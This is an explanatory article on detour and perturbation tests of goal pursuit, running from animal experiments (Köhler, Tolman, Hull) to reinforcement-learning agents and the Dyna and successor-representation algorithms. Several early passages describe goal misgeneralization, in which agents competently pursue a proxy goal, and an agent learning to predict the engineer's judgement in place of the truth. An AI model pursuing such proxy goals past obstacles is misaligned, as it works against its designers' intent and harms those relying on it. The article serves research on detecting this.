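# Detour, perturbation and replanning tests of goal pursuit in trained agents

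## What a detour test is and what each result would mean

In a detour test, an experimenter blocks the learned or most direct route to a target, leaves another route open, and observes what the subject does. Psychologists set such problems for dogs, chickens and fish at the start of the twentieth century, and Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 studies on at least 96 species. Machine learning researchers now set them for programs that have learned to move through mazes and video games. A subject that only repeats learned movements will run into the barrier, while one that pursues the target should go round it, although going round is weaker evidence of pursuit than it seems.

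The tests are particularly useful for agents that learned to pursue the wrong goal. They show whether such an agent breaks down at a new obstacle, which limits the damage, or finds a way past it and keeps pursuing the wrong goal, which can do much more damage.

### Agents, rewards and proxy goals

In this literature, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions from observations. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high reward become more frequent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a typical reward for mazes. The agent gets +1 for reaching a particular object, which ends the episode (one run of the task),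 and −0.1 for every other move. A six-step route therefore scores 0.5 and a ten-step route 0.1, while an agent that never reaches the object scores −20 over its 200 moves.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this in general form. A level θ is one particular layout. The value of a policy π in that level, under a reward function R, is

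$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

the expected sum of rewards over the states s and actions a that follow, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training pushes up the average of this value over levels drawn from the training distribution. A level unlike those is out of distribution.

Most of these levels are procedurally generated, meaning that an algorithm produces each layout and the agent keeps meeting new ones. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) instead trained agents on a fixed sequence of game levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers then drew the levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

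Training an agent on varied layouts does not determine which goal it learns. The intended goal is the one the designers meant the reward to teach. A proxy goal is something that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the agent appears to pursue instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin lay somewhere else, the agents generally still headed for the end of the level. The same ambiguity arises outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from correct labels to judge whether code works. It may learn to predict the truth or to predict what the human engineer would say, and only code that the engineer misjudges can distinguish the two.

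An agent can fail out of distribution in two ways. In a capability failure, it loses the skill itself and gets stuck or acts at random. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in the same agent. The agent moved through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, while another player that knew the order visited them too. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the other player with one that always took a wrong order, the agent steered competently through the obstacles but followed the wrong order and accumulated negative reward.

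Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the skill. The agent's behaviour only has to amount to doing some other task well, and the agent need not represent a goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability that an observed path is goal-directed. They compare how likely the path would be if the agent were aiming for some square of a grid with how likely it would be if the agent followed an arbitrary rule with no aim. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 for a path to the spot where the target had been in training, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random once off it. The method works on a small grid but quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so most researchers judge whether behaviour is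 goal-directed by eye or by counting where agents end up.

### Three ways to change a familiar task

A detour test is a kind of perturbation test. A perturbation test changes one feature of a familiar task, such as a wall, an object or the target's position, and records what the agent does. Three kinds of change are common.

An experimenter can block the route an agent has learned. In *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents walk from a home square to food every day. Some barriers vanish overnight and others appear, so yesterday's path may be blocked. An agent trained on procedurally generated mazes has no single learned route, so the experimenter blocks the direct route instead. An agent that responds by choosing a new course of action toward the same target is replanning.

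Moving the target during an episode is a harder test than moving it between episodes. An agent that reads the target's position once, at the start of each episode, and then follows a fixed plan will still reach a target that moved between episodes, but it will go to the old position if the target moves along the way.

The remaining change is to add obstacles of a kind absent from training. Their shape matters a good deal. Animal experiments use barriers that are straight or shaped like an L, a U or a V, and a subject can follow a straight barrier to its end but can leave the inside of a U only the way it came in. Kabadayi and colleagues also describe how an animal can solve the problem by accident, when it bumps into the barrier, gives up, wanders off and sees the food again at the end of the barrier.

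### A wall and a pocket on a small grid

In a grid 7 columns wide and 5 rows high, with row 1 at the top, the agent (A) starts at column 1, row 3, and the target (T) is at column 7, row 3. The direct route takes 6 steps. With a wall at column 4, rows 2 to 4 (the # cells below), the shortest route goes over or under the wall and takes 10 steps. Two more wall cells at column 3, rows 2 and 4 (the + cells), turn the wall into a pocket. The shortest route is still 10 steps, but an agent that has walked into column 3, row 3, can leave only by stepping left, away from the target.

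```
column  1 2 3 4 5 6 7
row 1   . . . . . . .
row 2   . . + # . . .
row 3   A . . # . . T
row 4   . . + # . . .
row 5   . . . . . . .
```

Four policies all reach the target in 6 steps on the open floor. The first is a memorised sequence of six moves to the right. The second is a reactive rule, "move right, and go up if blocked", which responds to the current observation without comparing future routes. The other two are planners that see the whole grid and take the shortest route, going over the top if two routes tie. One planner goes to where the target was in training, and the other goes to the target object wherever it is. In the last two rows of the table, the experimenter has moved the object to column 7, row 5.

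| Change to the grid | Memorised sequence | "Move right, and go up if blocked" | Planner seeking the old place | Planner seeking the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Target in 6 steps | Target in 6 steps | Target in 6 steps | Target in 6 steps |
| Straight wall | Pushes against the wall at column 3 | Clears the wall, stops at column 7, row 1 | Target in 10 steps | Target in 10 steps |
| Pocket | Stuck in the pocket | Stuck in the pocket | Target in 10 steps | Target in 10 steps |
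| Object moved, open floor | Stops at the old place | Passes the old place, stops at column 7, row 1 | Stops at the old place after 6 steps | Object in 8 steps |
| Object moved, pocket | Stuck in the pocket | Stuck in the pocket | Old place in 10 steps | Object in 8 steps |

### Ruling out simpler rules

The straight wall can reveal that an agent is replaying a memorised sequence, but little else. The reactive rule slides up the wall, crosses along the top row and stops two cells above the target. If it also moved towards the target's row once it was in the last column, it would reach the target in 10 steps, the same as a perfect planner. So an agent that takes the shortest route around a straight wall may not have compared any routes. Rerouting is evidence that an agent compares routes only where simpler rules would fail, as this rule would in the pocket.

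Getting out of a pocket doesn't prove that an agent plans, because some reactive rules can do it too. Mengers and Brock (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise*, built a robot controller that never searches over future moves. It combines a pull towards the target with a push away from obstacles. When the two oppose each other head on, the robot moves sideways along the obstacle, keeping roughly to the direction it was already taking, until they stop cancelling out. This controller solved all 100 simulated navigation problems with hollowed obstacles, while a conventional controller with a fixed field of pulls and pushes solved 55.

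Route length helps a little in distinguishing agents that plan from those that don't. The controller reaches the target but takes longer routes, and on the small grid an agent that enters the pocket and backs out needs 12 steps where a planner needs 10. This comparison is fair only if the agent can see the pocket from outside. Madani and colleagues' agents sense only the neighbouring cells, so even one that plans will walk into a dead end the first time. Mengers and Brock expect their method to fail where an early wrong move blocks later progress, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Such a test would be harder to pass without looking ahead.

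Madani and colleagues also compared agents similar to those in the table. One replayed yesterday's route, one greedily took any step that cut the distance to the food, and one kept a map of remembered barriers and replanned when its route failed. All of them explored the least-visited cells when their main rule failed. On 15-by-15 grids that never changed, the replaying agent averaged 39 steps, the greedy one 70 and the planner 18. When a tenth of the barriers changed each day and 2 per cent of moves went astray, the averages rose to 209, 99 and 80. Testing only on the unchanging grids would have made the replaying agent look much better than the greedy one.

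The informative cases can be so rare that they barely affect an average. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that receive their target as an input, reports results on 100,128 pairs of positions and, separately, on 2,336 pairs where heading straight for the target conflicts with the shortest route. On those 2,336 pairs, the new method's learned distances indicated a correct first move 70.9 per cent of the time, against 64.7 per cent for the comparison method.

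### Separating the proxy goal and obstructing the way to it

Walls alone cannot show which target an agent pursues. In the first three rows of the table the two planners do exactly the same thing, and they would under any arrangement of walls that leaves the object in its old place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a definition that fits. With R as the intended goal and R̃ as the proxy, a level is non-distinguishing if

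$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. When nearly all training levels are like this, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses almost no reward, and training has little to correct it with.

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with rats in a plus-shaped maze. A rat that always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm may have learned either to go to that place or to turn right. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a probe trial that distinguishes the two. The rat starts from the south arm, so turning right takes it east, while going to the learned place takes it west.

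Moving the object serves the same purpose on the grid, but on an open floor the memorised sequence and the planner seeking the old place both stop at column 7, row 3, so an observer cannot tell a blind habit from the pursuit of a proxy. In the last row, the observer can distinguish them because the memorised sequence and the reactive rule stay in the pocket, while the planners go round it to different squares. A test of a proxy goal has to separate the proxy from the intended goal and put an obstacle on the way to the proxy.

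The choice of square also matters, because an agent can reach the object by accident. If the experimenter had moved the object to the top right corner on the open floor, an agent following the reactive rule would have reached it by luck. A planner seeking the old place could also run into the object at column 7, row 5, if it went under the pocket instead of over it. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents by working out how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see.

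If an agent gets stuck, as in the last row, the result doesn't show what its target is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability rather than the absence of a goal. An experimenter can check this by testing the agent in the pocket with the object in its old place. If the agent fails there too, the pocket is too hard for it, and the experimenter can try an easier obstacle.

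## Detour experiments on animals and the dispute over what they showed, since 1890

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, compared iron filings with Romeo in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card for ever. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he finds a way over or around it. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing gets in the way, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary the path without limit. He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog inside a jar of water turned upside down in a pail. The bubbles stay at the top of the jar, while the frog, short of air, explores until it swims back down and out under the rim.

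James treated the pursuit of ends by varied means as the mark of a mind. His frog is a harder case than his Romeo, because restless exploring will get an animal out of a jar even if it doesn't know where the way out is. The criterion separates the frog from the air bubbles that stay trapped in the jar, but it doesn't settle whether the frog worked out a route or kept moving until it found one, which is what most of the later dispute is about.

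### Köhler's fences

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, put dogs, chickens and chimpanzees in front of wire fences with food on the far side. Kabadayi and colleagues recount that the dogs and chimpanzees usually went round, while the chickens often ran at the fence. Köhler reserved the word "intelligence" for cases in which an animal takes a roundabout course because something blocks the obvious one. He wanted the animal to be able to see the food, the obstacle and the whole way round, and to need only movements it already made, so that it would not fail from lack of information or clumsiness.

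Köhler used the shape of an animal's path to tell whether it had succeeded by chance or by insight, which for him meant grasping the problem as a whole before moving. An animal with insight runs round the fence in one continuous curve, while one that succeeds by chance zigzags in front of the fence and moves smoothly only after it has seen the food from beyond the end. Kressley (2006), in *Gestalt Psychology*, reproduces his sketch of a problem he set the orangutan Catalina, who climbed and used a rope to get a goal hanging about two metres from her cage. She succeeded, but Köhler attributed this to trial and error.

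A smooth run round a fence is weak evidence of insight by itself, since an animal that has gone round many fences will run a smooth curve round the next one too. The choice of apparatus also affects whether an animal can show insight. Maier (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, observes that Köhler's methods leave room for it, while those of the American psychologists Edwin Guthrie and Harry Harlow give an animal no chance to show it.

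### Three paths and two barriers

In 1930 Edward Tolman, of the University of California, and his co-worker C. H. Honzik found a way to test for insight without judging how an animal moved. Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*, describe the main experiment, which used a maze of raised runways. Three paths of increasing length led from one choice point to the food. The short and middle paths shared a final stretch before the food, which the long path bypassed. In training, the rats learned all three paths and came to prefer the shorter ones.

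Tolman and Honzik then put a barrier in one of two places. A barrier on the short path, before the middle path joined it, blocked only the short path. Rats that ran into it went back to the choice point and typically took the middle path. A barrier on the stretch shared by the short and middle paths blocked both, so only the long path still led to food. Rats that met this barrier by way of the short path mostly went back and took the long path, whereas a rat trying the paths in order of preference would have taken the middle path next and run into the same barrier again. Tolman argued that the rats had learned that the short and middle paths led to the same place, and so applied what they had found on one to the other.

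This result is more secure than the figures published with it. In 1991 Ciancia found serious flaws in the method, wrong or incomplete diagrams in later accounts (some by Tolman himself), and careless reporting of details such as the number of trials. But Bouchekioua and colleagues point out that Dove and Thompson had already repeated the experiment in 1943 with the worst flaws corrected, and their rats made the same choice.

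### Hull's ranked habits

Clark Hull, of Yale, built the most detailed reply, using only learned responses. Its central idea is a family of habits, which are different routes that begin in the same situation and end at the same goal (Hull, 1934, *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*).

Food strengthens the responses just before it more than earlier ones. The first turn into a short path comes closer in time to the food than the first turn into a long path, so it gains more strength. A rat at the choice point therefore tends most strongly toward the shortest path, then the next shortest, although it has never compared their lengths.

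Hull also needed a mechanism to link the different routes to the same food. Parts of the act of eating, such as salivating or small chewing movements, can happen before any food is there, and over repeated runs they come to occur earlier, until they begin at the start of the maze. The sensations they produce are then present at the start of every route to that food, so they become a cue for every one of the first turns, and reward on one route can then strengthen the others a little. *Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, notes that it is natural to describe a rat's learning that a right turn leads to food in terms of expectations. These early eating responses allowed Hull to explain the same learning in terms of stimuli and responses.

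When the preferred route fails, the animal's tendency to take it weakens, and the animal switches once its tendency to take another is stronger. As an invented example of what this predicts for the 1930 maze, suppose the first turns into the short, middle and long paths have strengths of 10, 7 and 4, and that one collision with a barrier reduces the strength of the turn that led to it by 7.

| Situation at the choice point | Short | Middle | Long | Next choice |
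|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier met yet | 10 | 7 | 4 | Short path |
| After hitting the barrier on the short path alone | 3 | 7 | 4 | Middle path, which is open |
| After hitting the barrier on the shared stretch | 3 | 7 | 4 | Middle path, which has the same barrier |
| The same, if the collision also weakens the middle path | 3 | 0 | 4 | Long path, which is open |

Ranked habits alone would lead the rats to choose correctly after the barrier on the short path, but to make a wasted trip after the barrier on the shared stretch. The rats mostly didn't make that trip, so explaining their behavior by ranked habits requires the extra assumption in the last row.

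Bouchekioua and colleagues explain the rats' choices in the 1930 maze by sensory preconditioning, which Brogden demonstrated in 1939. In sensory preconditioning, an animal first meets two neutral signals together, then meets one of them with something that matters to it, such as food or a shock. It then responds to the other signal as well, although that signal has never come with the food or shock. In the maze, the rats learned during training that the short and middle paths both lead to the shared stretch. A barrier on the shared stretch makes them avoid that stretch, and so they also avoid the entrance of the middle path, which they associate with it. A barrier on the short path alone does not make them avoid the middle path, because the middle path never led there.

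This is the strongest associationist reply, and it explains both results. But it requires the rat to store which path leads to which stretch and combine that with a new fact about one of the stretches. That is already a small map of connections, although one without distances or directions. The two sides here disagree less about what the rats can do than about what to call it.

Hull's account also covers facts that are hard to explain by insight. In his 1936 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Hull listed behaviour that any theory had to explain, beginning with how organisms at an obstacle often repeat the same wrong attempt. They would do this if the tendency to make that attempt took many collisions to weaken. His 1934 paper discusses an experiment by Valentine in which many rats at first kept to a long, familiar path after a shorter one had opened. They later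 switched, which practice alone wouldn't predict, since they had run the long path far more often. Hull proposed that food strengthens the first turn of a short path more per run than that of a long path, so the short path can overtake a much more practised habit.

### A path no rat had run

A route that an animal has never taken is harder for Hull, because there is no habit to rank. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, set out to test one, and began with a concession. As Tolman's theory then stood, to say that a rat expects food at a place meant only that, when hungry and put on its training path, it would run down it. An associationist would say that the rat had a tendency to run down the path, and the two theories would differ only in their words. So they wrote a detour test into the definition. It has the form

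$$(H\wedge T\wedge P\wedge B\wedge W)\rightarrow(E\leftrightarrow S).$$

Here H means that the rat is hungry, T that it has trained on the path, P that it is on the path now, B that a barrier blocks the path, and W that other paths lead off, one of which points straight at the place. If all of these hold, the rat expects food at the place (E) exactly when it runs down the path that points there (S). Experiments can then test whether any rats meet this definition.

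Fifty-six female rats learned to cross a round table, go through a short alley, turn left, right and right again, and run five feet to a food box. The only light in the room was a lamp just behind the box. After five full runs, each rat found the alley closed and 18 new paths radiating from the table. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6. An even spread over the 12 full-length paths would have put about 8 per cent there. Only five rats took either of the paths next to it. The rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose, and every one explored more than one other path first.

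One objection is that the rats simply ran towards the lamp. Tolman and colleagues answered that the rats had faced the lamp head-on in training, whereas on path 6 its light came at an angle of 50 degrees. The angles on the neighbouring paths were 40 and 60 degrees, so rats drawn by the light should have taken those paths nearly as often. Tolman and colleagues thought the rats used the lamp as a landmark to judge where they were. But the experimenters never moved the lamp away from the food, which would have tested the objection directly.

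Other laboratories did move the light, but it turned out to be a smaller problem than the original result. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) gathered 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original, and compared the choices in each experiment with random choices.

| Path chosen most often, if above chance | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
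| Next to the closed training path | 32% |
| No path above chance | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with no notable feature | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| Towards or away from a light or similar cue | 6% |

The figure for the shortcut is generous because it counts a preference for a path that was both the shortcut and next to the training path as a preference for the shortcut. None of the six studies in the 20 years after 1946 found a shortcut preference, even though two of them copied the apparatus and training closely. Ritchie, one of the 1946 experimenters, later used rats from a related strain and didn't find one either. The 1946 rats differed from most later ones in breeding, sex and earlier maze training, and some later studies scored choices differently. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that differences in method, alone or combined, don't satisfactorily explain why the first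 result stood out.

Lights didn't guide the rats in these later experiments. Gentry and colleagues built a circular version in which one path led straight to the food's location and the lamp, while the training path set off in the opposite direction. Most of their rats chose paths next to the closed training path and so ran away from both. Harley reported that more than 90 per cent of 126 rats chose one of the two paths beside the training path. These choices fit Hull's kind of theory better than Tolman's, since a rat that has learned to leave the table in a certain direction will pick a path in nearly the same direction. But untrained rats also favour the paths beside the closed one, unless the experimenter removes the closed path, so the layout accounts for part of the preference.

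An animal could also find the shortcut without a map by keeping a running sum of its own turns and distances. Consistent with this, the four blind rats that Young and colleagues tested preferred the shortcut. But errors add up in such a sum, so the choices should scatter over the paths next to the shortcut, and the rats in the 1946 experiment took those paths less often than chance. This pattern made the original result striking, and it is hard to explain with any of these theories.

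Experiments on people also show a fault in the 1946 definition. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) had people walk through virtual copies of the maze. With no distinctive cue near the goal, participants didn't pick the corridor that led most directly to it. When the light stayed in place, many more took the shortcut, but they were no better at pointing to the goal afterwards than those who hadn't. By the 1946 definition, someone who can point to the goal but takes another corridor doesn't expect the goal to be where they pointed. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices* (2023) likewise found that people walking on a treadmill in virtual reality often searched inefficiently when they could have taken a shortcut. Failing to take a new route is therefore poor evidence that someone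 doesn't know where the goal is.

The 1946 experiment remains much better known than the attempts to repeat it. Duvelle and Grieves count 191 citations for it and 70 for the most cited replication attempt. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, knows of no psychology textbook that mentions the failed replications. These failures don't refute Tolman's 1948 idea of a cognitive map, an internal representation of places and the relations between them, because other behavioural and neural evidence also supports it. Rats can find their way around changes in places they already know. In an earlier experiment, Duvelle and Grieves and their co-workers changed the connections between four rooms, and the rats adjusted their routes. The rats' place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot, still signalled where the animal was but didn't reflect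 which connections had changed. So the brain may represent where places are separately from which routes between them are open. Taken with the 1930 result, this is fairly good evidence that rats replan among known routes, but the evidence that they invent new ones is poor.

### Hidden goals, first trials and transparent barriers

Later researchers varied the barrier and the view of the goal, which separated several abilities that Köhler's fences had tested together. Kabadayi and colleagues divide the tests by whether the animal can see the goal throughout the detour or loses sight of it after setting off. A visible goal can draw the animal again at every step, but once the goal disappears, the animal has to rely on something it has kept from the start.

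Octopuses have been tested on a harder kind of detour, in which they lose sight of the food. They saw food behind a barrier, swam into an opaque corridor and chose between two exits, only one of which led to the food. They chose correctly about three times in four. Jumping spiders do well on a similar problem. They see prey on top of a pole, then must climb down and walk to it by one of two routes while the prey is out of sight. Some researchers regard this as planning. Others argue that the spider solves the problem step by step, scanning the scene and following its edges, without ever holding a route in mind.

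Repeated trials make it harder to judge whether an animal plans its detours, because by the end of a long series it may be following a habit even if it planned its first trip. Thorndike, who tested chickens at the start of the twentieth century, found that after 75 to 80 trips by a roundabout path they tended to ignore a shortcut he had opened. Dogs also tend to stick to a detour they have practised. Hull's 1938 model explains gradual improvement by proposing that collisions with the barrier weaken the pull of the direct path until the pull of the indirect one is stronger. The model is less able to explain why some animals improve abruptly after one success and why some species do well from the first trials. Regolin and colleagues, who tested chicks, suggested that some abrupt improvement happens only because the animal gets over the stress of a strange place.

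For these reasons some experimenters give each animal a single trial and several possible routes, which makes a lucky success less likely. The first trial is also useful because rats facing a new problem often pause at a choice point and look one way and then the other, while their place cells represent places further along the possible paths. Both become less common with practice.

Animals can also fail a detour test when they know the way round. Cats, dogs, mice, chickens and human infants all do better when the barrier is opaque than when they can see the goal through it, and many animals do better when the goal is farther away. The usual explanation is that seeing a reward close by makes the animal want to reach straight for it, and it has to suppress that impulse. Researchers have therefore used detour tasks to test self-control. The simplest version uses a transparent cylinder, open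 at both ends, with food in the middle. The animal first learns to reach in from the side of an opaque cylinder, so if it later bumps into the transparent one, it probably isn't because it doesn't know the solution.

In a comparison of 36 species on the cylinder task, great apes did best, and species with larger brains tended to score higher. Ravens, crows and jackdaws, whose brains are far smaller, later matched the apes. Parrots did poorly, although their brains also hold a great many neurons. Lesion studies in marmosets suggest that detour tasks draw on at least two abilities. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex struggled with a transparent box, but overcame this after long training on an opaque one. Monkeys with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned the opaque box but had trouble applying the solution to the transparent one. A low score may also reflect only unfamiliarity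 with glass.

### Detours without a map

Some systems with no map pass tests that researchers once took as evidence of one. In a test by Regolin and colleagues, chicks saw a goal through a barrier, then had to turn away from it and choose among four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Walker and Miglino gave the same problem to robots with no built-in map and no stored position of the goal, and 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment, about as well as the chicks. Kabadayi and colleagues rightly conclude that chicks may still use a representation of the goal but that the task doesn't require one. Choosing at random would have given about 12 of 24, so beating chance on this test is weak evidence of such a representation. It is more useful to compare an animal's performance with that of a simple machine in the same apparatus.

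The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no neurons, gets out of a U-shaped trap. It moves towards food by following the rising concentration of dissolved sugar, which draws it into the dead end. As it crawls it leaves a trail of slime, which serves as an external memory of where it has been. It tends to avoid ground already covered in slime, so it gradually covers the trap and spreads out round the side. Chris Reid and colleagues showed in 2012 that it did much worse when they had coated the whole floor with slime beforehand, which made its own trail useless.

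Rats leave scent, so experiments on them need the same control. In 1946 the experimenters turned the table between rats but left the radiating paths where they were, so a rat could have smelled where earlier ones had gone. Later studies that rotated the paths too, or washed the maze every day, found no convincing preference for the shortcut.

Robot engineers worked out how far wall-following can go. In 1987 Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov described a robot that knows its own position and that of the target but can sense an obstacle only by touching it. It heads straight for the target. When it hits something, it follows the edge all the way round, remembers the point on the edge closest to the target, returns to that point by the shorter way and sets off again. It always arrives if there is any way through, and the length L of its route is never more than

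$$L\le D+1.5\sum_i p_i,$$

where D is the straight-line distance to the target and the p's are the perimeters of the obstacles it may meet. The 1.5 comes from one full circuit of each obstacle plus at most half a circuit back. Such a robot would escape the pocket in the small grid described earlier, although it stores only a few positions and never compares two routes in advance. A cruder robot that just keeps one hand on the wall can circle a free-standing block for ever.

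A robot of this kind heads straight for the target until it touches something, so an experimenter can learn more from a subject's path before it reaches the barrier than from whether it arrives at the target. But turning aside early excludes only rules that work by touch. An animal that sees the barrier can also turn early by steering for its nearest visible edge, so the layout should make that edge lead to the longer way round or to a dead end.

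The 1930 maze also placed barriers at two different points, so a rat could choose the shortest open path in both cases only by taking account of where it met the barrier. A rat that always took the middle path after a collision would be right when the barrier closed only the short path and wrong when it closed the stretch shared by the short and middle paths. A rat that always took the long path would find food in both cases, but would miss a shorter open route in the first.

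## Blocked mazes as tests of learning algorithms, 1990–2026

Psychologists could only infer what a rat had stored about a maze from its choices, but in reinforcement learning the programmer decides what the agent stores. Researchers can build one agent that stores only a value for each move and another that stores a map, then close a path in the same maze to see which one adapts. They began making this comparison around 1990, and have since also used it to work out which algorithm the choices of a rat or a person most resemble.

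### Dyna and its two mazes

In 1990 Richard Sutton described Dyna, a family of programs that learn a model of their surroundings while acting in them and plan with that model at the same time. The simplest, Dyna-Q, keeps two tables. One holds a number Q(s,a) for each action a in each state s (here, a cell of the maze), which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. The other is the model, which records the cell and the reward that followed the last time the agent took that action there. After each real step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate:

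$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the gap between what the agent has just found and its earlier estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. To plan, the agent then picks n remembered moves at random from the model and makes the same adjustment for each, as if it had just repeated them. With n = 0, it learns only from real steps.

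Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows how much planning helps an agent learn a maze of 9 by 6 cells. Without planning, the agent took about 25 episodes to settle on a near-shortest route. With five imagined moves per real step it took about five episodes, and with 50 it took three.

The blocking maze changes while the agent is still learning. A wall lies between start and goal, with a short path around its right end. After 1,000 steps the right end closes and the left end opens, so the best route is now longer. Dyna-Q runs into the closed end and gets no reward for a while, but eventually finds the new opening. It recovers because planning with the outdated model sends the agent to the blocked path, where hitting the wall corrects the model.

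In the shortcut maze, the only route at first is a long one around the left end. After 3,000 steps, a shorter route opens on the right, while the left stays open. Dyna-Q never takes the shortcut because the old route still works. Its model still has the right end closed, so more planning only strengthens its preference for the left. It makes occasional random moves, but would need a long run of them toward the opening to find it.

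A variant called Dyna-Q+ solves this by counting the time steps τ since the agent last tried each move. In planning, it treats the reward for that move as $r+\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$, where κ is a small constant, so the agent eventually retries moves it has neglected. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut and also did better in the blocking maze, although it continually rechecks walls that haven't moved.

An agent that ignores a shortcut may be planning well from an outdated map. Thorndike's chickens might have ignored his shortcut out of habit, or because they had not looked.

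### What an agent can store

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) divides Tolman's experiments into those that change the reward, for example by putting food in a new place, and those that change the connections between places, for example by closing a passage. Algorithms differ in which of these changes they can handle without further practice.

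A model-free algorithm stores only long-run values, such as Q. If a passage closes far from the start, the value of the first move doesn't change until the agent has made trips that link that move to the blocked passage. A model-based algorithm stores which state follows each action and what reward comes with it, and calculates long-run values from these facts at each decision. Correcting one entry therefore affects every route that uses it, but repeating the calculation for each decision takes a lot of computation in a large maze. Hull's ranked habits resemble the model-free approach, and Tolman's map resembles the model-based one.

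Peter Dayan proposed something in between in 1993, the successor representation. For each state, the agent stores how often it will visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. Let T(s,s′) be the probability of going from s to s′ in one step under the agent's current policy. Multiplying T by itself t times gives the probabilities after t steps, so the table of expected discounted visits is

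$$M=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t T^t=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots$$

If r lists the reward in each state, the values follow from one multiplication:

$$V=Mr.$$

This is almost as cheap as looking up a stored value, and it keeps the layout of the maze separate from the location of the reward. The agent can learn M without ever storing T. After each step from s to s′, it moves the row for s towards one visit to s itself plus γ times the row for s′:

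$$M(s,:)\leftarrow M(s,:)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s+\gamma M(s',:)-M(s,:)\right].$$

A row therefore changes only when the agent passes through that state again, and this is why a blocked path causes trouble.

### A worked example with two routes

Suppose an agent can go from S to G through A, which takes two steps, or through B and C, which takes three. It gets a reward of 1 on entering G, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the short route the reward comes one step after the first move, so the route is worth 0.9. On the long route it comes two steps after the first move, so the route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

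To choose between its two moves at S, the agent stores a row of M for each move and counts visits starting from the state that move leads to.

| Move from S | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to G | Value with reward at G | Value with reward at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| To B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The experimenter now moves the reward from G to C and places the agent at each of these states to learn what is there. This changes the list r but not M. The next time the agent is at S, it multiplies the old rows of M by the new rewards, gets 0 for A and 0.9 for B, and heads for B, though it has never earned a reward by going that way to C.

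Suppose instead that the reward stays at G and the experimenter closes the link from A to G. When the agent is placed at A and finds the link closed, it updates what it has stored for moves from A, but the two rows for moves from S still include the old visits to G. The values of those moves therefore remain 0.9 and 0.81, so from S the agent still heads for A and is blocked. A model-based agent changes one entry in its table of connections, recalculates and goes to B.

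| Change, which the agent meets only where it happened | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Heads for A | Heads for A | Heads for A |
| Reward moves from G to C | Heads for A | Heads for B | Heads for B |
| Link from A to G closes | Heads for A | Heads for A | Heads for B |

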